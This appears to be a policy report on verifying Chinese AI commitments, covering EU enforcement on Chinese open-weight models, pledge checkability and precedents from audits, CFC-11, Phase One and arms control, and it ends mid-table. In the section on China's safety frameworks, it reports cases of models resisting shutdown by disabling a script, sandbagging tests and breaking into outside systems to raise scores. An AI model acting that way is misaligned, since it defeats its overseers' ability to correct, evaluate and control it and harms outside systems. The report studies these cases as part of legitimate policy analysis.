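China might retaliate even if the EU acted lawfully. In June 2025 the EU excluded Chinese companies from large public contracts for medical devices, and within weeks China imposed similar limits on European companies. That dispute was openly about trade. An order against a single model, supported by published tests that anyone could repeat on the weights, would give Chinese officials less reason to treat it as an economic attack. They might still retaliate, so the Commission should order a model's withdrawal from the market only when the danger is serious.

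The Chinese government also has reasons to keep the European market open. Zhang suggests that regulators in Beijing consider a strategic arrangement with the EU to preserve access for Chinese models. Accepting European testing requirements would be a reasonable concession in return.

### Europe needs these models too

European companies are adopting Chinese models quickly. Zhang reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 percent by switching to a DeepSeek model. Companies also have a political reason to switch. In June 2026, American export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide, which showed European customers that a foreign government could cut off their access to a model.

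A threat to remove every Chinese model would therefore hurt Europeans and might not be credible. But the economist Alicia García Herrero, whom Zhang quotes, warns that Europe cannot depend on Chinese open models either, because China may restrict them. Companies that have already downloaded one can at least keep using it even if either government objects.

The Commission can reduce disruption for European users by acting against one version of a model at a time and giving businesses time to move to another. It could still act immediately against the developer's own chatbot. In the longer run, a credible threat to restrict market access depends on having good alternatives, whether from Mistral or from several foreign suppliers.

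### Thirty-six people

Weak enforcement is the most serious objection. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. National authorities, which are responsible for most products built on other companies' models, are also behind. Only eight member states had named their contact points by March, seven months after the deadline, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

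Even companies with European offices have been slow to cooperate. In March, an AI Office official complained that larger developers hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). In November, Pour Demain and others warned in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and argued that the EU should be able to check claims about compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

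Fines may be impossible to collect from a company without European assets. Four EU data-protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, a total of about €90 million, and by late 2025 it had not paid. A Chinese court would be even less likely than an American one to help the Commission collect a fine. The Commission's power would therefore depend on how much a Chinese developer needs European services and customers. It has real power over Alibaba but very little over a laboratory that only publishes model weights.

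Open weights make a small staff more effective, since testers need neither the developer's cooperation nor a visit to China. The AI Office could start with the few Chinese models that Europeans use most, test each within days of release and publish the results. It should test comparable American and European models in the same way. Publishing a poor result would warn European companies even if the Commission never imposed a fine.

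## Which Chinese commitments can be checked

Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but most Chinese commitments on AI are much harder for outsiders to check. Some set no date or don't say who must act. Others are clear enough but concern things that only the Chinese state can see.

### Six questions

A checkable commitment answers six questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
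3. By when?
4. What evidence would show that they had done it?
5. Who can see that evidence?
6. What happens if they fail?

"Checking" a rule can mean confirming that it exists, which only requires reading it, or learning whether companies follow it, which requires looking at what they do. It can also mean finding out whether the rule reduces a risk, which is harder still.

A regulator could truthfully report almost perfect compliance with China's rules on labelling AI-generated content even if most deceptive AI videos reached viewers without a label. Suppose 98 percent of the videos made with registered Chinese services carry the required label, but only 40 percent of deceptive AI videos come from those services, and half of those videos lose the label when somebody copies or re-records them. Only about 20 percent of deceptive videos would then reach viewers with a label.

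The table applies the six questions to the main Chinese pledges and rules.

| Pledge or rule | Who must act | What they must do | By when | Evidence | Who can see it | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Both states, by implication | Keep human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No date | None specified | Nobody outside each state | Nothing stated |
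| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Named companies, including Zhipu | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and hold back models that exceed them | February 2025 | The framework | Everyone | Bad publicity |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments, 2024 | 17 named companies | Test models, set up safety teams, disclose limitations | Testing before release; otherwise no date | Whatever a company publishes | Depends on the company | Nothing stated |
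| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Countries and companies in general | Cooperate on risk assessment and standards | No date | None specified | Not stated | Nothing stated |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Nobody; it is guidance | Consider the listed risks and remedies | No date | None specified | Not stated | Nothing |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | AI services and online platforms in China | Add visible and hidden labels | Since September 2025 | Labels in the files | Anyone who can use the service | Penalties under Chinese law |
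| Registration and testing, 2023 | Generative AI services for the Chinese public | Pass a security assessment | Before launch | Official list of registered services | Everyone sees the list; the regulator sees the results | No lawful launch |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording doesn't cover the information behind the decision. A country could let software judge whether missiles were incoming, give a commander four minutes to approve the response it recommended, and still claim that a human had decided. The Pentagon had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

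Later accounts have made the statement sound firmer than it was. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes an agreement that only humans "will hold nuclear launch authority". That would be a rule about the chain of command, and the two leaders did not set one out.

No outsider can check even the weaker version. Satellite images can show missile silos but not the software a command centre runs. Neither government would let foreign inspectors in, and engineers could change the software after an inspection.

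China will probably keep the promise anyway. The Communist Party has always guarded its control of the army, and leaders who worry about the loyalty of generals are unlikely to hand a launch decision to a model. MacCarthy and Schonander make a similar point about both countries. Because China probably has its own reasons to keep this promise, the statement is poor evidence that it would keep one it found inconvenient. The statement would be somewhat more informative if each government published which steps, from the first warning to the launch order, a human must perform.

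### What Chinese companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. Each also agreed to publish its thresholds before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed a few days before the deadline, according to MLex (2025).

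The promise to publish a framework was the easiest company promise to check. The month after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, showed that none of the three companies had published one. MiniMax and 01.AI had barely had time, but Zhipu (now Z.ai) had had nine months. Z.ai broke its promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that it still had no framework by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

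Mistral also missed the deadline, so the failure was not limited to Chinese companies. Publishing a framework also does little to bind a developer, since the developer can rewrite it. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line.

In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and 13 other companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, noted that the commitments closely resemble the Seoul text but omit a major element, a promise to set red lines. The companies did promise to have experts attack their models before release, with priority for performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company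 could keep that promise without testing whether its model helps someone build a weapon or break into a network.

There are signs that some signatories have acted on parts of the text:

- ByteDance, whose cloud company signed, has a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.
- Alibaba published a report on how it aligns its models, attacks them in tests and screens their output, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* described.
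- DeepSeek included safety results for R1 in a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it had released the weights.

A European official could not tell from any of this whether these companies test every model before release. DeepSeek's results came too late to affect decisions about downloading R1.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments and tests models. Its safety benchmark had covered subjects such as a model's "appeal for power", but its update for early 2025 reported only how often models made things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. All 15 models did so more than 10 percent of the time. CAICT disclosed more that November, reporting that most of the coding models it had tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse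 for hacking (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). A state body has little reason to invent bad news about Chinese companies, so this finding deserves more trust than a favorable one would. For its 2026 assessments, CAICT invited companies to register (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so developers with weak models can opt out.

### Grades for developers

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

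| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had each received a D six months earlier. The experts graded general safety practice, not whether companies had kept their promises. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so they may do more than they publish. But both signed commitments that include a promise to disclose their safety measures, so their low grades for information sharing (D for Alibaba, D- for DeepSeek) are fairly direct evidence that they have disclosed them poorly.

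A company can also act more cautiously than its published commitments require. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. A delay sets back a company that competes by giving models away, so it is stronger evidence of caution than a published framework would have been. However, Z.ai had no published threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what result would make it delay the next model or keep the weights private permanently.

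### Plans that nobody can break

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 contains detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. China has moved faster on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which adds to China's influence.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 has a similar weakness. It warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", and responds that assessment of the flaws open models pass on "should be strengthened" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That wording is too vague for anyone to show that a company has violated it.

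The standards committee TC260 has published a new version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September, most recently on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about the dangers. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose during tests, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Yet it calls promoting innovation the first priority, and its list of *anquan* risks includes foreign export controls.

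These frameworks are useful evidence of what Chinese regulators understand. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as a way for the CAC, China's internet regulator, to stay influential without issuing new binding rules. China's revised Cybersecurity Law also mentions AI but gives developers no new duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

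### Rules with dates and numbers

China's binding rules are easier to check. In the interview with ISDP, Abram counts five main ones since 2021, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services, labels and AI companions.

The labelling rules are the simplest for a foreigner to test. A European agency could make 300 images with a Chinese service and check the hidden data in each file for a label. If all 300 had one, the agency could be 95 percent confident that the service omits the label from less than 1 percent of its images. The main obstacle would be opening an account, since many Chinese services require a local telephone number. Nobody appears to have published a large audit of this kind.

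Registration has the strongest penalty in the table, and its tests are precise. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. But most of the questions concern political and other forbidden speech. The CAC publishes the names of the services that passed but not their scores. A laboratory that only posts weights online may not need to register.

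The CAC's newest rules, on AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A legal commentary from the University of Cologne explains that providers must carry out a security assessment when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and must remind users when they have chatted for two hours without a break. A tester could check the reminder by chatting for two hours. The CAC can evidently write checkable rules, so its guidance on extreme risks may be vague because of indecision rather than poor drafting. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that Chinese leaders had put AI safety up for discussion but "haven't made up their mind" about it.

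### Rewriting a vague pledge

In the Alliance's commitments, companies promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Negotiators could make this checkable one step at a time.

| Addition | New wording | What an outsider can now tell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Companies adopt appropriate measures | Nothing, since any measure might be appropriate |
| Who | Each signatory that publishes a model's weights must act | Which companies have a duty |
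| What | It removes the model's safeguards and has it attempt 20 agreed hacking tasks, 50 times each | What counts as a test |
| When | It finishes before publishing any model after 1 July 2027 | Whether the test is late |
| Evidence | It publishes the results and a digital fingerprint of the tested file along with the weights | Whether it tested the model it released |
| Access | An independent laboratory has the model for 30 days before release | Whether the results are right, while there is still time to act |
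| Consequence | The weights stay private if the model completes more than two tasks; the Alliance publicly expels a company that ignores this | Whether anyone enforces the promise |

The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing a single number in the model changes the code, so someone would notice if a company tested a weak version and published a strong one.

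The number of attempts matters as much as the tasks. If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, a company that tries five times has a 59 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. With 50 tries, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. If a pledge left the number open, a company could make its model look less capable by testing it less.

Chinese companies could probably agree to publish test results, because some already do. They might also agree to give an independent laboratory early access if the laboratory were Chinese. Foreigners could then repeat the tests once the weights were public. The threshold would be the hardest part to agree on. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI. Even full compliance would reduce the risk only a little if a developer outside the agreement had already released an equally capable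 model.

### Domestic rules or international promises?

The Chinese government made some of the rules above for its own purposes and backs them with officials, budgets and penalties. In that respect, they are more dependable than a diplomatic text. For example, the CAC would not stop registering chatbots because of a dispute with Washington over Taiwan.

Domestic pledges in China can also become law. Singer recalls that recommendations from Alliance working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments might also become law, but two years later no binding rule turns them into limits on extreme risks.

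*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a Chinese law on frontier developers at least as strong as California's would do more for China's credibility than any number of speeches. The essay doubts that American leaders will listen while every Chinese frontier company has worse safety practices than xAI. The Future of Life Institute now ranks Z.ai and Alibaba above xAI overall, but xAI still has better grades for risk assessment and its safety framework, the subjects such a law would cover.

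The argument against relying on domestic rules is that they serve domestic aims. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the Chinese state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Asia Society's observers at the 2026 Shanghai conference found that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance, so they are unlikely to test for dangers the regulator has not asked about. CAICT gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

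The Chinese government can also change a domestic rule without consulting anyone abroad. It softened several parts of the AI companion regulation between the draft and the final version. An international promise at least gives other governments grounds to ask for an explanation.

China's domestic rules are the better guide to its conduct when a danger also threatens the Party, such as fraud or an uncontrolled AI agent in a Chinese power grid. When the victims would mostly be foreigners, those rules are a poor guide, so other governments need a specific promise. Z.ai has not produced the framework it promised, which suggests that such a promise achieves little unless someone in China is responsible for enforcing it.

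A foreign government would therefore do better to ask China to add to a rule the CAC already enforces than to ask for a new declaration. The CAC could add hacking and biological misuse to its registration tests, apply the tests to published weights, and release the scores. Some in China are interested in having such results count abroad. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new standards group, proposed in March 2026 that countries explore recognising each other's evaluations. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of China's police ministry, so European regulators should agree to recognise only the tests they can repeat themselves.

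## What earlier agreements with China show about verification

Most of China's commitments on AI are less than three years old, so there is little record to judge them by. Some of its agreements on other subjects are much older, and outsiders have checked several of them closely.

### Company audits

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must use auditors whose files are open to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator. For years the Chinese government blocked inspections of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrets and sovereignty. A 2013 memorandum on sharing audit documents for investigations made little difference, and China lost nothing by ignoring it.

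Congress created a penalty in 2020. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, companies would have to stop trading on American markets if their auditors remained out of the inspectors' reach for three years in a row. More than 200 Chinese companies were listed there. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) gives the three tests it used to judge whether its access was complete:

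- Inspectors choose the firms, audits and suspected violations without consulting Chinese officials.
- They see complete audit papers and keep what they need.
- They can question anyone who worked on the audit.

More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether China would allow inspections. They inspected eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, deliberately including types that China had previously withheld, such as audits of large state-owned companies. They requested documents in two batches to see whether Chinese officials would meet both deadlines, and the officials did. In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing inspections.

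Thomson Reuters reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four by PwC, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work. The PCAOB had expected problems like these because it often finds them when it first inspects a firm. It later fined several Chinese firms and penalised three KPMG partners.

China did keep some audit files from inspectors. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors could still examine the companies' older audits, but not their future ones.

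The inspections continue, though some American officials doubt that China is cooperating fully. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators the PCAOB's new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's chairman watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, on the first visit to mainland China by a head of the agency, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) described the visit as part of an effort to keep the agreement going.

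### CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, gave China until 2010 to stop making the gas CFC-11 for uses such as insulating foam. Governments report their own production, and according to those reports it had ended everywhere by then.

Scientists can check the reports because CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years. In May 2018 an American-led team showed that worldwide emissions had been rising since about 2012. Rigby, Park and colleagues then looked for the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Readings at these stations stay at a steady background level when the wind comes from the open ocean and jump when it comes from a place that is releasing the gas. The team used weather models to trace the polluted air back to its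 origin and estimate how much each region had released.

The scientists said in Dialogue Earth that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than before the rise, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers. The agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* attributes 40 to 60 percent or more of the global increase to eastern China. A later peer-reviewed paper, *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, puts the share at around 60 percent. The source of the rest is unknown, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable monitoring stations nearby.

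Chinese authorities closed some of the illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019). Measurements at the two stations showed that by 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, lower than before the rise. Chinese enforcement probably caused much of the drop, and the government had little reason to protect small factories that used a banned gas to save money.

The damage is only partly repaired, because foam made during those years could still contain up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, which will leak out slowly. Eastern China also still emits carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates the amount at 7,600 tonnes a year, give or take 1,700, based on about 12,000 air samples. These emissions do not prove a new violation, since factories may still use the chemical as a raw material.

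### Commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement did not ban ordinary espionage. The two governments also planned regular ministerial meetings and a hotline.

No inspector could check compliance with the pledge, so the public evidence came mainly from American security companies that investigate break-ins for their customers. CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had targeted seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies within about three weeks, beginning the day after the announcement. FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, reported a longer-term decline, from about 60 active break-ins a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016.

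FireEye's numbers probably reflect a real decline, but the agreement cannot have caused all of it, because the decline began in mid-2014. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. American officials threatened sanctions in the weeks before the agreement. Some hackers may have become better at hiding.

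The improvement did not last. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was stealing intellectual property through cyber intrusions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement. American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers the next month but could not arrest them.

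### Phase One

In January 2020 the United States and China signed the Phase One trade deal. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The extra purchases were to reach $77 billion in 2020 and $123 billion in 2021. Liberty Street Economics (2021), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, called these targets "extremely ambitious".

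Anyone could follow the goods purchases month by month using customs data from both countries, as *US-China phase one tracker* (Bown, 2021) did. *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022) found that China had promised to buy $502.4 billion in total and bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent. That was $13.6 billion less than if purchases had stayed at their 2017 level.

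The American government's figures differ slightly, though the difference barely matters for judging compliance. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) gives a commitment of more than $535 billion and a shortfall of more than $217 billion, so China bought about 59 percent of what it had committed to buy.

It is harder to say how much of the shortfall was China's fault.

| Category | Share of the target reached | Main influences |
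|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 83% | Sales recovered from the trade war; swine fever in China raised demand for pork |
| Services | 52% | The pandemic stopped most travel |
| Cars | 39% | Carmakers had moved production out of the United States during the trade war |
| Energy | 37% | American producers had warned that they lacked the capacity |
| Aircraft | 18% | Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes grounded the model; the Biden administration also accused China of holding back orders |

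The purchases were a dated, measurable benchmark of the kind Stec recommends, but they depended on airlines, tourists and the COVID-19 pandemic as well as on the Chinese government. It is fairer to hold a government to something it does itself, such as issuing a licence or publishing a document. The wording of such a commitment still matters. Under the same deal, China promised to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express to operate there, but did not promise to approve them.

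The parties had 90 days to settle a complaint, after which either could take proportionate action. China had not made all the purchases by the deadline, but the American government did not open a formal investigation until October 2025, almost four years later. By then the two countries were negotiating new purchases.

The purchases promised in 2026 show how much clear wording helps. In mid-November, *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) cited Bloomberg's report that China was close to its soybean target but unlikely to meet the $17 billion pledge on other farm goods. The White House announced that pledge in May, but the Chinese government never formally confirmed it, and the American government did not explain how much was due in 2026 or when the period began. *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026) reported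 no American wheat or corn sales to China in the then-current marketing year.

### Food names and the Belt and Road

Since March 2021 the EU and China have promised to protect 100 of each other's regional food and drink names from imitation. These geographical indications include champagne and feta. The agreement is easy to check, because a European producer can buy a suspicious bottle in a Chinese shop and read the label.

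Stopping the imitation is harder. Stec reports that implementation has lagged because Chinese law does not give producers enough of a basis to bring dedicated geographical-indication cases to court. The agreement names each protected product, but producers also need courts that can act on their complaints.

Italy's memorandum on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure and trade links, had the opposite weakness. It encouraged cooperation on transport, trade and investment but set no amounts for China to buy or build. Italy signed it in March 2019, the only member of the G7 group of rich democracies to do so. Between 2019 and 2022, Italy's exports to China rose from about €13 billion to €16.4 billion, while its imports from China rose from €31.7 billion to €57.5 billion. Italian politicians were disappointed, but China had not broken any promise.

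Italy's memorandum with China would have renewed automatically after five years, so Italy had to give notice to leave. It did so in December 2023, and the next year it agreed a new three-year action plan with China. The exit was orderly because the memorandum had set a date for it. An agreement that nobody can check is less risky if a government can leave it easily, though Italy would have been safer if the memorandum had expired unless both sides renewed it.

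### Chemical weapons

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare factories that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends international inspectors to check the declarations, usually with a few days' notice. Factories can hide equipment unrelated to the inspection to protect commercial secrets.

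Inspectors have visited Chinese sites several hundred times, by the Chinese government's count, and have confirmed that China's declared former weapons plants no longer make weapons. They have not publicly accused China of a violation, but most of their reports are confidential, and routine inspections cover only declared sites.

The treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, and the other country has no right to refuse. The US State Department has said for several years that it cannot certify China's compliance because of concerns about research on toxins and on drugs that could be used as weapons. Yet no member, including the United States, has ever demanded a challenge inspection of any country. The right is of limited use if governments are afraid to exercise it, because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might lead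 the accused to demand one in return.

The treaty also requires Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical weapons its army left in China at the end of the Second World War. Japan agreed to finish by 2007 but has since pushed the deadline back three times, to 2012, 2022 and 2027. Much of the delay is technical, because workers have to dig up old, leaking shells by hand while OPCW inspectors watch. But Chinese diplomats regularly complain about it, with some justification.

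### China's view of Western promises

Chinese officials have a stronger example in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was a party. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and other governments lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in May 2018, after international inspectors had reported ten times that Iran was observing the main limits. It then restored its sanctions and penalised Chinese companies that bought Iranian oil. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

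The inspectors did their job, but no clause in the agreement penalized the United States for leaving. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what would happen if China let foreigners examine its AI laboratories and the next American president cancelled the benefits China had received in return.

The agreement's snap-back clause caused another dispute in 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used it to restore United Nations sanctions and China and Russia called the move invalid. Even a clause written to take effect automatically can leave governments disagreeing about whether it has been used lawfully.

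China's complaints about Phase One are weaker. In *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*, a China Daily report, Wang (2026) quoted the commerce ministry's position that China had fully carried out its commitments. The purchase figures contradict that claim. The ministry also accused the United States of violating "the spirit of the agreement" by tightening export controls and restricting investment. The agreement's purchase targets did not depend on export controls, and Bown found that Chinese companies bought more American chips and chip-making equipment partly because they feared new controls. The complaint still matters for AI, because China would probably repeat it if the United States tightened chip controls during a safety agreement.

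China also makes its own cooperation conditional. In November 2026 it said that further farm purchases would depend on still-pending tariff cuts that the two countries had agreed in September. European negotiators should expect the same treatment if they promise computing time or market access and deliver it late.

### Finding a breach and ending it

| Case | Precise target? | Independent measurement? | Access needed inside China? | Penalty ready? | Did China have its own reasons to comply? |
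|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yes, three tests of access | Yes, American inspectors | Yes, and China granted it | Yes, removal from American exchanges | Yes, its companies wanted American capital |
| CFC-11 | Yes, an end to production for most uses | Yes, air samples taken abroad | Not to find the region; yes to find the factories | Weak; mainly embarrassment and possible loss of treaty funding | Yes, the state gained little from illegal foam |
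| Commercial hacking | No, it depended on intent | Partly, by private companies | Yes, but nobody had it | Sanctions threatened beforehand | Mixed; theft helped some Chinese companies |
| Phase One | Yes, dollar amounts and dates | Yes, customs data | No | Tariffs possible after 90 days, but nobody used them for this | Some; it wanted to stop the trade war |
| Food names | Yes, a list of products | Yes, goods on sale | Chinese courts must act | No | Some; Europe protects Chinese names too |
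| Belt and Road | No | Trade data, but no target to compare them with | No | Italy could leave | Little reason to buy more from Italy |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, at declared sites | Yes, and China grants it | Slow and political | Yes, it wants Japan's old weapons removed |

In several of these cases, detecting noncompliance was easier than correcting it. Bown's figures already showed by June 2020 that China was at 54 percent of where it should have been, and governments didn't need secret intelligence to find this out. European producers can see imitation products on the shelf. Good evidence didn't lead to much correction in either case, because nobody with the power to change the outcome had enough reason to do so.

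The audit and CFC-11 cases went better, for different reasons. In the audit case, the penalty came first and made detection possible. In the CFC-11 case, foreign scientists found the problem through air samples, but closing the factories depended on Chinese officials, who had the power to do so and no strong reason to leave them open.

A breach may leave lasting harm even after it ends. The CFC-11 in old foam will keep leaking, and a company cannot recover the advantage it lost when a rival stole its designs. A breach of an AI agreement would also leave lasting harm if a dangerous model's weights were already public.

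### How much seven cases can prove

These cases are well known because someone checked them and wrote about the result. The table cannot include violations that nobody discovered, so it may make verification look more reliable than it is. News coverage, however, may make China look less compliant than it is, because the agreements China keeps attract less attention than those it breaks.

Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of the five features. Even if each feature were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven. In the three cases that went best, China had its own reasons to comply and there was also independent measurement, so the table cannot show which of the two mattered more.

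The audit case offers the best evidence about penalties because it shows how China acted before and after one was introduced. China kept inspectors out for years under a memorandum that carried no penalty, then let them in less than two years after Congress passed a law that did. Other things had also changed, including the Chinese economy, which had weakened and made foreign capital more welcome, but the timing is hard to explain without the law.

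Even a few cases can disprove sweeping claims. China sometimes lets foreign inspectors examine sensitive material, so it is wrong to rule out inspections of AI developers on the grounds that China would never accept them. The Phase One trade deal shows that a numerical target and a deadline are not enough to ensure compliance.

### The nearest equivalents in AI

A promise to test open-weight models before release is most like the agreement on food names, because outsiders can examine the product without permission but someone in China has to act on what they find. The Cyberspace Administration of China would be better placed to act than the Chinese courts have been for European cheese makers, because it already decides which AI services may launch.

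A secret AI training run would be harder to detect than CFC-11 from foam factories, which drifted as far as Korea, because a model on a private server gives off nothing so easy to identify. However, AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because far fewer organisations are involved than in foam making. A China Focus student essay puts the number at the frontier at about two dozen in the United States and China together, so a regulator could know all of them by name.

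Verifying commitments about unreleased models or the size of training runs would require access for inspectors, as audits and chemical plant inspections do. The audit protocol is a useful model for the terms of that access because it let inspectors choose what to examine and see complete records. European governments would also need to offer a benefit that Chinese developers valued as much as Chinese companies valued a New York listing. Some developers would probably give up the benefit before inspectors arrived, as PetroChina did with its listing.

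A pledge not to use AI to steal business secrets would have the same weaknesses as the 2015 agreement, since outsiders would have to determine both who carried out an attack and why. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan is more like Italy's memorandum, in that neither sets targets.

Verification of AI agreements would also have to work much faster. Scientists took more than five years to publish evidence of the rise in CFC-11, and American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit firms' files almost two years after the law that threatened delisting. A developer may release several generations of models in two years, so evidence that late would mostly concern systems no longer in use.

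## Testing models and auditing developers

A European laboratory cannot tell from a downloaded Chinese model whether the developer tested it before release or uses a stronger one internally. It needs the developer's cooperation, and probably the Chinese government's, to find out.

### Four levels of access

| What the tester has | What the tester can learn | Promises it can check | Chinese consent |
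|---|---|---|---|
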